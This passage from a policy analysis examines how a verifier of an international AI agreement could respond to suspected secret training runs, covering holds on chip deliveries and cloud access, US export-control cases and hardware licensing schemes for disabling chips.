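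Fisher later named three conditions for this extra value, which Sunstein quotes: uncertainty about future costs and benefits, a prospect of reducing that uncertainty over time, and at least one irreversible alternative. All three hold for a verifier that has an unexplained power reading, an inspection due in three weeks, and the option of lasting sanctions. It should hesitate over those sanctions even when the probability of a violation would justify them if no more evidence were coming. Rauchs and Willinger (1996) report in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* that their subjects' choices strongly supported Henry's prediction, so people apparently respond to this logic in practice.

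The result assumes that the information arrives whatever the government does. Fisher and Krutilla concede that if people could learn only by developing the land, some irreversible development might be worthwhile. An operator hiding a training run could wipe its logs during the wait, and the verifier might then learn less by waiting than by acting.

Economists also disagree about how far the result extends beyond all-or-nothing choices. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that it applies widely and that other economists had mistaken some sufficient conditions for necessary ones, though they accept that there are exceptions. The argument is therefore better supported when a verifier decides whether to impose sanctions now or later than when it decides how many weeks a hold should last.

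### When waiting is also irreversible

In the forest example, doing nothing keeps every option open. But if a forbidden training run is under way, a verifier that does nothing can lose options. Once the state has finished training the model and copied the file, the verifier can demand that it delete every copy but has no sure way to confirm that none survives.

*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) describes a similar conflict in climate policy. A power company that installs equipment to cut emissions can't recover the money, which is a reason to wait for better evidence. But greenhouse gases remain in the atmosphere for many years, which is a reason to act early. Pindyck cites work by Charles Kolstad showing that when both kinds of loss are present, uncertainty can raise or lower the best initial level of emissions.

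In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Sunstein objects that precautions can cause irreversible harm too, for example if a country replaces fossil fuels with nuclear power, which carries lasting risks. He also argues that permanence alone does not justify costly precautions. An undeclared training run cannot be undone whether it produces a mediocre model or a dangerous one, but stopping it matters much more if the model would be dangerous.

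For AI, much depends on how soon the run would finish. Suppose an inspection will settle the matter in 30 days, and a shutdown in the meantime would certainly stop any forbidden run. Let L be the permanent loss if the state completes and copies a forbidden model, and K the permanent loss to a compliant developer from the shutdown. Let q be the chance that a forbidden run, if there is one, would finish within the 30 days. Counting only these permanent losses, the shutdown is better than waiting when

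pqL > (1 − p)K.

If the probability is 27%, as it was after the power alarm, and L is 100, then shutting down a run that is certain to finish in time is justified when K is below about 37. If the run has only a one in ten chance of finishing in time, K must be below about 3.7. The same level of suspicion can therefore justify a shutdown near the end of a run but not near the beginning.

### When a mistaken hold costs more

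The harm a hold could do should be examined just as carefully. Suppose the delayed chips are for a model due this quarter, the developer is in a close race, and a mistaken hold does 8 units of harm instead of 1. If the benefit against a violator is still 9, a hold taken alone is justified only if the probability of a violation is at least 8/(9 + 8), or 47%, instead of 10%. The power anomaly, at 27%, no longer justifies it. At that probability, the hold would gain an average of 2.4 units from stopping violators and lose 5.9 from harming compliant parties. It would be worthwhile only if a mistaken hold did less than about 3.3 units of harm.

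The hold's greater harm also affects the next step. If a supervised shutdown still adds 10 units of benefit and 5 of harm, the hold and shutdown together are worth imposing above 13/(19 + 13), or 41%. That is lower than the 47% threshold for the hold alone, so the verifier should do nothing below 41% and impose both measures at once above it, rather than starting with the hold alone.

An inspected state has an incentive to exaggerate the harm from every delay. Its real losses depend on release schedules and contracts that it may want to keep secret, so the verifier will struggle to tell a loss of 8 from a loss of 1.

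### Duration and repetition

A hold usually becomes harder to undo the longer it lasts. At first, a developer can use spare chips and reschedule its work. Later, its customers sign contracts elsewhere, its engineers take other jobs, and its rivals pull ahead. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) discuss health and environmental risks in which the damage depends on accumulated exposure. The risk of asbestosis, for example, seems to depend on how long a person has been breathing in the fibres.

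Each extension of a hold should therefore have its own threshold. Suppose a second month would add 3 units of benefit against a violator and 2 units of harm to a compliant state. It is worth imposing only if the probability of a violation is above 2/(3 + 2), or 40%. If a third month adds the same benefit but 5 units of harm, the threshold rises to 63%. On the original figures, a 27% suspicion that nobody has confirmed or explained would justify the first month but not the second.

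Repeated short holds can do as much damage as a long one. Four 30-day holds in a year delay a developer's deliveries by a total of 120 days. After two interruptions, customers may also expect a third and split their orders or leave, and the government may stockpile chips or fund a domestic supplier. These changes persist after each hold is lifted. If a meter keeps flagging the same compliant site, a verifier could therefore do lasting harm through holds that each seemed easy to reverse.

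## Withholding chips and cloud access on suspicion

A verifier with a doubtful power reading could stop new chips from reaching the suspect data centre, or stop its owner from renting computing power abroad. Nobody has tried either under an AI agreement. But the United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022, often on evidence short of proof, and cloud companies have cut off customers on their own judgment. These cases give some idea of how fast each measure works, what it misses, and how much of the damage goes away afterwards.

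### Stopping deliveries

Anyone who controls the supply of chips can hold shipments. The manufacturer can refuse to ship, or the exporter's government can require a licence for the sale and then not issue one. The US government also claims authority over many chips that foreign factories make with American software or equipment, so it has a say over most of the world's advanced AI chips.

The order can take effect within a day, but it affects a training run much more slowly because installed chips keep working. Suppose the data centre with 100,000 chips expects another 5,000 each month. A 30-day hold leaves it with about 95% of the computing power it would otherwise have had, and a run already under way continues almost as before. A hold has far more effect on a run that hasn't started. If a state has 20,000 chips and needs 80,000 more to begin, it can't start the run while the hold lasts.

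Broad restrictions do eventually affect installed chips. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that companies on the US trade blacklist struggle to get spare parts and updates for equipment they already run. Negotiators could exempt parts and updates from a hold, which would keep the harm to a compliant operator small.

A hold can fail if its target learns of it in advance and stockpiles. According to IFP, a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, news of planned US limits on high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, leaked almost six months before the limits took effect in December 2024. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, used the time to stockpile a year's supply.

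### Suspending cloud access

Tang and Tran (2026) point out in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that cloud providers already measure each customer's use for billing and can revoke access in real time. Revoking access would stop a training run on rented chips at once. The provider can do this itself, or a government with authority over the provider can order it.

The measure affects only work on someone else's machines, so a state that trains a model in its own data centres loses nothing. Even a customer that depends on rented chips may have downloaded a checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. If so, it can resume training wherever it finds enough computing power.

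Customers can also hide a large job by splitting it among many small rentals. Experts whom Tang and Tran consulted thought that if a developer could divide a sensitive job among ten clusters, providers might have to start monitoring at a tenth of the size that worries governments. Providers would then have to scrutinize many more harmless customers and compare payment details and usage patterns across accounts to find customers who are working together.

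Restricting only chips or only cloud access can push demand from one to the other. Tang and Tran expect tighter cloud rules to lead some customers to buy or smuggle chips, and easier chip sales to reduce demand for rented chips. A verifier that suspects one developer would usually need to restrict both.

### The evidence that US export control requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, runs American export controls. It has several ways to interrupt a sale before anyone proves a violation.

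| Step | Evidence needed | Immediate effect | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exporter's own duty | Awareness of a "high probability" of a violation | The exporter must not ship | A satisfactory explanation, or a licence |
| Red-flag letter | Warning signs about a sale | The exporter must investigate | The exporter explains the signs |
| "Is informed" letter | Reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to see a significant risk | The recipient needs a licence | Officials grant licences or withdraw the requirement |
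| Unverified List | An official check that nobody could complete | The buyer must sign a declaration and loses access to licence exceptions | A completed check |
| Entity List | The same reasonable cause as for the letter | Every exporter needs a licence, which officials usually refuse | A unanimous committee vote |

The first step relies on private companies. *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (Lichtenbaum, 2025) explains that the law treats a company as knowing about a violation if it is aware of a high probability of one. Officials can create that awareness by publishing a warning. In May 2025 the bureau published 11 red flags for AI chip sales, according to Freshfields' *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule, Issues Notice of “High Probability” Enforcement* (2025). They include a buyer whose installation address is unknown and a cloud company that cannot confirm that its users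 are based outside China. An exporter that sees a red flag must ask questions. If the answers don't explain it, the exporter must either drop the sale or consult the bureau and wait.

An "is informed" letter notifies one company that a particular kind of sale needs a licence. Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*, a law firm's account of changes in 2022, describes a version that officials can deliver orally if they follow up in writing within two working days. The main weakness of these letters is that they bind only the recipient. In May 2026 the bureau announced that it would enforce a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Chinese companies' operations outside China. An Nvidia official said this changed nothing for Nvidia because a letter had already imposed such a requirement on it, according to Aaj News' *US takes step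 to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms*. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) reports that other sellers may have had more than a year to make such sales, and that the guidance let buyers keep running chips they had bought without a licence.

By contrast, officials can put a buyer on the Unverified List without suspecting a violation. Under eCFR's *§ 744.15 Restrictions on exports, reexports and transfers (in-country)*, they can list a buyer if it cannot show what happened to the goods, if they cannot find it, or if its government blocks the check. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes the list as an option when there is too little evidence for the Entity List. The burden of proof is on the buyer, and a successful check gets it off the list. Of nine Chinese companies removed in October 2022, seven had been added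 only that February.

A buyer that stays unverified may be moved to the Entity List. Under the 2022 policy, if the buyer's government prevented a check for 60 days, officials would put the buyer on the Unverified List. After another 60 days without a check, they would begin the process of adding it to the Entity List. A company could therefore be listed because its government refused to cooperate, which is hard on the company. The rule would be fairer in an agreement between states, because the government that refused the inspection would also face the response.

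To add a company to the Entity List, officials need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts," that it has been involved in activities against US interests or poses a significant risk of becoming involved, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025). They need the same evidence to send the letter Akin Gump describes, although the letter restricts one seller and the list restricts all of them. The main difference is that several departments have to vote on a listing. Under the break-even rule, a response that does more harm to an innocent buyer should need stronger evidence, unless its benefits increase in the same proportion.

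None of these phrases has an official numerical threshold. A 27% chance of a violation, as estimated after the power alarm, could plausibly count as a "significant risk" but hardly as a "high probability". If so, the government could blacklist a buyer on evidence too weak to make a private exporter liable for selling to it.

Companies are harder to remove from the Entity List than to add. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, adds companies by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote. One department can therefore keep a company on the list when the others want to remove it, which is a poor arrangement for a measure that is supposed to be temporary. A listed company can ask for removal, and the committee has 30 days to answer once it receives the request, but the Bureau of Industry and Security may review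 the request first.

Listing also misses companies that officials haven't named. The US listed the Chinese server maker Inspur in 2023 but not its Californian subsidiary, Aivres. *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) cites a New York Times investigation which found that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, and that Chinese customers ultimately used the servers.

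### TSMC and Sophgo

In October 2024, analysts took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a die, the piece of silicon that does the computing, made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The die matched one TSMC was making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied any business relationship with Huawei. In November, the U.S. Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop supplying advanced AI chips to Chinese customers more generally.

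In January 2025, about three months after the supplier acted as a precaution, the department imposed an open-ended restriction by putting Sophgo and related companies on the Entity List. Its published reasons included their support for China's advanced computing and a "risk of diversion to Huawei", but no finding that Sophgo had passed on the dies.

In a rule issued the same week, the department also shifted the burden of proof to chip factories. A factory must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless an approved designer ordered them or the factory can rebut the presumption another way. This goes further than watching for red flags because the factory cannot ship while the chips' status is unresolved.

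These measures may have prevented later diversions, but they could not recover the dies. IFP estimates that Huawei obtained more than two million dies through shell companies, enough for about one million of its newer processors.

### The H20 and China's turn to domestic chips

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with US limits on chip performance. By spring 2025, Chinese technology companies had ordered about 1.3 million H20s, worth more than $16 billion. Separate US rules banned exports of such chips for use in a supercomputer in China, and IFP argued that the buyers would probably break those rules.

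IFP's first piece of evidence was the size of the order. To stay below the supercomputer limit, the buyers would have had to divide the chips among about 500 data centres with fewer than 2,700 chips each, which would be odd because large clusters are much more efficient. The second was that Tencent, one of the buyers, appeared to have already trained a large model on H20s. IFP calculated that the training would have taken at least four months on a cluster below the limit. Neither piece of evidence proved that anyone had built a banned supercomputer or would use the new chips for one, and IFP conceded that an innocent explanation was theoretically possible.

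On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that H20 exports to China required a licence, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a supercomputer. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for inventory and orders it could no longer use. In July it said it would apply to resume sales. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) protested by letter, but the first licences followed in August. Nobody had publicly cleared the buyers of the original suspicion. US officials linked the reversal to trade negotiations, and the government asked for 15% of the revenue from the sales.

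Demand did not simply return. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia at the end of July over alleged security risks in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. Similarly, two months after Washington allowed sales of the more powerful H200 in December 2025, Nvidia had sold none to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Tang and Tran cite reports that Beijing was approving imports selectively, sometimes requiring buyers to also buy domestic chips under a "70:30" ratio.

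It's difficult to say how much of this the April stop caused. China had been trying to replace American technology for years, and Tang and Tran suggest that it may also have been using the imports as a bargaining tool or to gain time. Its own industry couldn't fill the gap quickly. They cite an estimate that the H200 policy would let China buy almost a million chips, more than twice the number of comparable ones its factories were expected to make in 2026. FDD reports that the Chinese military continued to seek Nvidia chips while using more of Huawei's.

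The evidence that the restrictions reinforced an existing policy is therefore stronger than the evidence that they created one. Even reinforcement matters for reversibility, because Washington could not make Beijing willing to depend on American chips again, however quickly it lifted the restrictions. Tang and Tran warn that each added control may shorten the period in which the US has any leverage.

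A hold would then hinder a violator less and harm a compliant state less. The break-even probability might not change, but the verifier would gain less from acting.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, was one of Nvidia's larger customers. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 after noticing signs that it might be diverting chips, according to the Department of Justice (2026). In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list, and US agents inspected the company's premises with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

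The government put Megaspeed on the Entity List in November 2026, 17 months after the inspection. According to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), the government cited a "significant risk" of involvement in diversion but did not say that any diversion had occurred. *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026) reported that Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Chinese technology company Alibaba, which reportedly owns one of the six companies added with Megaspeed, says that company never diverted restricted chips.

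The evidence probably reached the level of a "significant risk" before November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four departments had wanted the listing for months, and that the Commerce Department controlled the process. Donald Trump explained the delay by saying that earlier action could have caused a "blow-up with China", according to ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). A low evidentiary threshold permits early action but doesn't guarantee it. In the meantime, the most immediate restriction was Nvidia's own refusal to sell. Officials could not lift that restriction themselves or rely on other sellers to adopt it.

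### Two suspensions by Microsoft

The two best-known cloud suspensions of 2025 show what a sudden cutoff does, though neither concerned AI training. On July 18 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by the Russian company Rosneft. Four days later, Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services. Nayara objected that it had paid for the services and received no warning, and that neither US nor Indian law required the suspension. It took Microsoft to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services on July 30. By then Nayara had turned to an Indian email provider.

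The dispute was about whether the EU sanctions that triggered this suspension obliged Microsoft to act in India. Nobody disputed that the sanctions existed, since the EU had published them. A cloud provider that operates under several legal systems may have to decide such a question quickly, with its own liability in mind, unless an agreement settles in advance whose instructions it follows.

The second case concerned what the customer was doing. On August 6, the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened a review, which relied on the company's own business records because Microsoft did not look at the customer's content. On September 25, Microsoft announced that it had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some of the unit's storage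 and AI services.

Seven weeks had passed since the article. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of Microsoft's European data centre within days of publication. Microsoft's caution reduced the risk of wrongly cutting off a customer, but it also gave the unit time to move its data. A provider could reduce this conflict by freezing large transfers out of the account while it investigates, though it would need to decide how much evidence would justify a freeze.

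### Remote access after the November 2026 rule

The chip restrictions that Washington announced shortly before the November summit are meant to close the gap between controls on chips and controls on cloud access. Under the new rule, exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under US arms embargoes, including China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule took effect on November 19 and applies wherever the data centre is.

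Regulators set the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed adjusted for the precision of the calculations. That equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or less than 1% of the chips at a 100,000-chip site. Linked data centres count together under the rule, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading one customer's work across a connected network. Splitting work among unrelated providers remains harder to detect.

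The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some US-owned buyers. The commerce secretary judged that these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The suspicion applies to whole countries, so a compliant data centre in Malaysia needs a licence because of what others there might do.

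Data centres that already provided these services have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule thus influences cloud access by threatening to withhold later chip shipments from data centres, without switching off customers' accounts.

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export-control law to cloud services, but the bill had not become law when Tang and Tran wrote in February 2026. They thought the law was especially uncertain for foreign customers who use chips in the United States, since no chips cross a border when those customers log in.

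### How far each measure can be undone

Both measures are easy to lift, but whether the target regains its position depends on what the supplier does in the meantime. IFP notes that several buyers are waiting for every chip Nvidia makes, so a supplier has little reason to keep a suspect customer's order in storage. If 5,000 chips due in March go to someone else and the next free production slot is in September, a 30-day hold delays the customer by six months. The harm could then be closer to 8 units than to 1, as in the earlier example of a close race. The parties could avoid this by storing the chips in a supervised warehouse and releasing them on the day the hold ends.

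A cloud provider can do something similar by saving the running job, preserving the customer's data and reserving its chips. Reserving 20,000 chips for 30 days at $2 per chip-hour would cost $28.8 million. If the provider rents the chips to others instead, the customer may get its account back but have nowhere to run the job.

Time lost to a cloud suspension is easier to make up than time lost to a hold on chip deliveries, because a provider with spare capacity can lend the customer extra chips afterwards. But a suspension immediately interrupts work in progress, while a short hold may hardly affect a developer that has chips to spare. Before imposing either, the verifier would need to know whether the suspected run depends on rented chips, installed chips or chips that have yet to arrive.

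Trust is the weakest point for both measures. Nayara found another email provider within days, and Beijing kept discouraging American chips after Washington had reopened sales. Tang and Tran observe that owning hardware is less exposed to policy changes than renting it, so a cloud suspension may persuade even a cleared customer to buy its own chips, which another cloud suspension would not affect.

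### What would differ under an agreement

In all of these cases, one government or company judged the evidence and chose the response, and the target's government had not agreed to the rules. US officials also use the controls to limit China's computing power whether or not a particular buyer has done anything wrong, so a buyer can't expect to regain full access by proving its innocence. Under an agreement, each side would accept in advance that the other may withhold supply on certain evidence, and the side imposing a hold would have to end it when the suspicion was resolved. Neither side could trade a hold for concessions on an unrelated subject, as happened with the H20.

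A temporary hold also adds almost nothing if few chips are being delivered. Washington already blocks most sales of its best AI chips to China, and Beijing discourages some of the sales that Washington permits. For a hold to matter, the two governments would first have to agree on a regular supply of chips or cloud access, which American advocates of strict controls would probably oppose for the same reasons they opposed selling the H20. The US doesn't depend on China for AI chips, so China would have to find something else to withhold.

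As China makes more of its own chips, a hold on foreign deliveries will cover a smaller share of its supply. An agreement could also require the inspected state to stop deliveries from its own factories to the suspect site. The same rule would apply to American data centres. But the verifier would depend on the suspected government to carry out this hold, and would need inspectors or sensors at the factories and the data centre to confirm that no chips had moved.

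## Shutting down or remotely disabling chips already in use

A hold on shipments barely slows a training run on chips that a state already owns. To stop a run at the data centre with 100,000 chips, someone has to cut the power, or the verifier has to refuse to renew a permission that the chips need to operate. Inspectors could supervise a power-down today if the host government agreed, but today's AI chips lack the features needed to make them depend on a permission.

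### Supervised shutdown

The operator's own staff would probably cut the power, because they know the equipment and their government is unlikely to let foreigners do it. They would first save a checkpoint of each job and move urgent services to another site. Then they would turn off the servers hall by hall, leaving on the lights, fire systems and data storage. Inspectors would count the chips, seal the switchgear, and put meters on every power supply to the building, including the backup generators.

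Confirming that chips are off is much easier than working out what running chips are doing. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that no published study measures how often power-based detection of training raises false alarms, but that gap matters little when the permitted load is close to zero. If each chip, with its share of servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the full site of 100,000 chips draws 140 megawatts. If the chips are off and the remaining lighting, storage and standby equipment draws 3 megawatts, restarting just 2,000 chips would nearly double the reading. Inspectors still have to count the chips, because low power use at the site doesn't show whether any have been moved elsewhere.

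A saved checkpoint makes the shutdown of a training run reversible. If the operator saves one every two hours and someone cuts the power without warning, the run loses an average of one hour's work. An orderly shutdown loses almost none. But a violator could also copy the checkpoint and finish training elsewhere, so the two sides would need to lock the storage under a joint seal, or at least monitor the data links out of the building.

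### What a shutdown costs

A rough estimate of the value of the lost computing is

cost = chips × hourly rental price × 24 × days.

At $2 per chip-hour, shutting down 100,000 chips costs $4.8 million a day, or $48 million for ten days and $144 million for 30. Restarting them would cost another $9.6 million if testing machines and replacing failed parts took two days. The operator saves only about $270,000 a day on electricity, at $80 per megawatt-hour.

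The rental price reflects the market value of the computing, which may be far less than a developer in a close race would lose from a month's delay. It may also overstate the loss if a third of the chips were idle anyway. Still, it gives the parties a starting point for compensation without requiring the operator to show its contracts to a rival.

The formula also gives the cost of false alarms. If each of the 50 sites in the earlier example had 100,000 chips and every false alarm led to a ten-day shutdown, the average of 2.45 false alarms per round would cost compliant operators about $118 million, or $1.4 billion a year with monthly checks.

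Powering down only half the chips would reduce the cost of a shutdown from $144 million to $72 million. If a suspected run has 20 days left and the inspectors need 30 days to reach a conclusion, the run would complete only about 15 days' worth of work in that time. But the verifier doesn't know how much of the run is left. If only ten days are left, the run would finish on day 20, before the inspectors reach a conclusion, and the parties would have paid for a shutdown that didn't prevent it.

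### How an operating licence works

A host government can turn inspectors away. Operating licences reduce its ability to do so, because the chips stop unless somebody keeps approving their use. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a detailed design based on small circuits called security blocks:

1. When the chip powers on, each block has a usage allowance of zero, and the chip can't do useful work.
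2. The block generates a random number and sends it to the authoriser, usually through the chip's owner.
3. The authoriser signs that number with a secret key. The signature is the licence, and it is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits, then adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit of the allowance. At zero, the block halts the part of the chip it controls.

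The public key can check a signature but can't produce one, so the chip contains no secret that would let its owner write licences. The random number prevents anyone from reusing a licence. Petrie would scatter thousands of these blocks across each chip, with every block controlling a simple function the chip needs. He estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100.

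Petrie explains that there is no reliable way to send a stop signal to chips whose location is unknown, which may be shielded and have no internet connection. A chip that needs a licence to run stops when it receives nothing, so hiding it doesn't keep it running. Engineers call this a deadman's switch. The drawback is that a licence can fail to arrive for many innocent reasons, and the chip stops whether the cause is a broken cable or a refusal.

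The allowance is measured in operations rather than days, so a one-day licence covers a day's work at full speed, and an idle chip keeps what it has. The allowance also resets to zero whenever the chip loses power. This helps against theft, because anyone who unplugs chips to move them will need new licences at the other end. But an operator cleared after a supervised shutdown would also need new licences for all 100,000 chips before restarting. Unless the authoriser has promised those licences in advance, lifting the shutdown requires a second decision, which gives somebody another chance to object.

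### Three designs

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious system called FlexHEG. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor", which sits between the chip and the outside world. This processor could verify claims about the chip's work, such as the total computation in a training run, and could also enforce rules. It could encrypt a model before it leaves the enclosure, possibly so that only specified chips can decrypt it. This would solve much of the problem of copied checkpoints.

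Offline licensing is the simplest of the three ideas. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a system in which a chip performs operations only if it has a licence. Governments might adopt it, the paper suggests, if the risks justified it or for less trusted users. In a RAND version that Ansari describes, a chip without a valid licence slows to 1% of its performance instead of stopping.

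| Design | Time between renewals | Effect of a lapse | Who approves | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded off-switch | About a day, or a month in one variant | Essential functions stop | One authoriser, or several acting together | Circuit design on paper; needs research and development |
| FlexHEG | About three months for required updates, adjustable | The chip stops | Anyone from the owner to a quorum of states | Needs research and development; strong physical security could take several years |
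| Offline licensing | Not fixed; a licence could cap the amount of computing | Speed falls to 1% | A licensing authority | Needs research and development, but resembles a feature Intel already sells |

Falling back to a slower speed has some advantages over halting chips completely. At 1% speed, 100,000 chips do the work of 1,000, so a run with 20 days left would need about five and a half years. The operator could probably still save a checkpoint and retrieve its data, whereas with a complete halt it may lose the latest work.

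None of this is close to deployment. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and another four years to get them into enough chips. If work began in January 2027, enough chips would have them between mid-2032 and early 2035. Petrie has also proposed a firmware version that uses security features already on existing chips, which would be ready sooner but give less protection against someone with physical access to the chips. For most of the chips that governments are worried about today, cutting the power is the only option.

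### How long a licence should last

A verifier that refuses to renew licences has to wait for the old ones to run out. Suppose a suspected run has 20 days left, its chips all renew on the same day, and the suspicion arises at a random point in the licence cycle. Daily licences would stop the run within a day. With 30-day licences, the run has a one in three chance of finishing first, and with 90-day licences the chance is 78%. A three-month interval may be fine for keeping security software current, but it's usually too long for interrupting a run like this on suspicion.

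Short licences are worse for honest operators when something breaks. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so that engineers have time to restore a failed network connection, and suggests delivering licences by satellite link or on storage devices as a backup. But a reserve that carries a compliant data centre through a ten-day outage also lets a forbidden run continue for ten days after the verifier refuses to renew.

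Petrie and colleagues would make the FlexHEG interval programmable, so that the parties could shorten it when tension rises. This helps more with later suspicions than with the current one, because a chip that updated yesterday may not receive the new interval until its next update, and the suspected run could be over by then.

### Lost keys and absent signatories

An expired licence is easy to renew as long as the authoriser still has the secret key. If every copy of the key is lost, nobody can issue another licence, and nobody can install a replacement key because the matching public key is part of the circuit. Petrie lists this as a risk because an attacker who destroyed all the keys would permanently disable the chips. He recommends keeping encrypted backups in several countries and protecting them with special hardware. He also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips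 to limit the damage from a stolen key, which would also limit the damage from a lost one.

Dividing the authority among several parties protects against theft but can make accidental lapses more likely. Suppose each of five key holders has a 2% chance in a given year of being unable to sign when needed. If all five must sign, the chance that at least one can't is almost 10%. If any three are enough, the chance of failure drops to about one in 13,000. That figure assumes the failures are independent, but a war could easily leave three key holders unable to sign at once.

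Two key holders are too few. If both rivals must sign, each can stop the other's chips by withholding its signature, which leaves room for political misuse. If either signature is enough, each will license its own chips and the switch won't stop them. The smallest sensible arrangement adds a third holder, perhaps the agreement's technical secretariat, and accepts any two signatures. An accuser would then have to persuade the secretariat to withhold its signature too before the chips stopped.

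Ansari notes that designers of shared control over training runs have yet to settle what should happen when a signatory doesn't respond. The choice affects who carries the burden of proof. If silence counts as refusal, the inspected party suffers when an email is lost or a ministry is on holiday. If silence counts as consent after, say, 48 hours, the verifier must object in time and give a reason. The second rule seems better for a response that starts on thin evidence, but the hardware treats silence as refusal by default, so someone would have to sign on the silent party's behalf.

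### Hospitals and banks on the same chips

If 10,000 of the 100,000 chips run services for hospitals and banks, cutting power to the whole building would stop those services too. Rental prices are a bad measure of this harm. An outage that lasts an hour and costs the cloud provider very little could still cause a patient's death, which is irreversible.

Licences allow finer control, because the authoriser could keep renewing licences for the 10,000 chips and refuse the rest. A violator would try to get its training run classified as a hospital service, so the authoriser could restrict how many protected chips can work together. Small groups of chips can answer doctors' questions but are poorly suited to training a large model. Petrie and colleagues list a maximum cluster size as a minimal rule for small-scale uses, and also consider a set of workloads that nobody could later forbid.

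Slowing the chips to 1% of their normal speed would do little to protect such services. A radiologist might tolerate a scan analysis taking more than three minutes instead of two seconds, but a bank could not tolerate a similar slowdown when approving a card payment while the customer waits.

A fault in the licensing system could be much worse than a mistaken decision about one site. O'Gara and colleagues warn that successful attacks could do significant harm once AI runs critical infrastructure or essential services. An attack on the authoriser might stop every chip that relies on the same key, including those in hospitals, whereas the damage from a supervised shutdown is limited to one site.

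### When a state says its chips are missing

If inspectors expect 100,000 chips and find 97,000, the government may say that someone stole the other 3,000, or that a contractor scrapped them without keeping records. This may well be true, since a government can lose track of chips as easily as their manufacturer can. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive told senators on December 3 that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China. But the missing chips could also be the start of a secret data centre.

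When licensed chips go missing, the verifier can stop issuing licences for them, whereas with ordinary chips it has to decide whether to believe the state's explanation. If the chips are really gone, the state loses nothing. If the state has hidden them, they stop working when their current allowance runs out. If they are in a repair depot that the inspectors forgot, leaving 3,000 chips idle costs $144,000 a day until someone finds them. Because a mistake does so little harm to a compliant state, the verifier can act on weak evidence. If the benefit of acting against a violator were 9 units and the harm from this mistake were 0.1, acting would break even at about a 1% probability that the state had hidden the chips.

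This is probably the best use of remote disabling, but the authoriser needs to know which chip each request comes from, or at least issue no more licences than the number of chips inspectors have counted. One variant of Petrie's design helps by giving each security block a permanent identifying number. Chips made before the system existed will keep running whatever the authoriser does, so a state that has lost old chips remains as suspect as before. The parties also need a rule for chips that turn up again. If the verifier can refuse them licences forever, a temporary measure becomes confiscation. A fair rule might restore their licences once inspectors have checked them for tampering.

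### Whether either side could trust the switch

A rival with enough money and unrestricted access to its own chips may eventually defeat any protection. Ansari argues that protections should therefore have to reveal tampering, as in nuclear inspections, rather than make it impossible. Petrie's design is meant only to prevent unauthorised use of more than 10,000 chips. A state would gain little from unlocking a few hundred, and unlocking 100,000 would take time and leave more evidence for inspectors to find.

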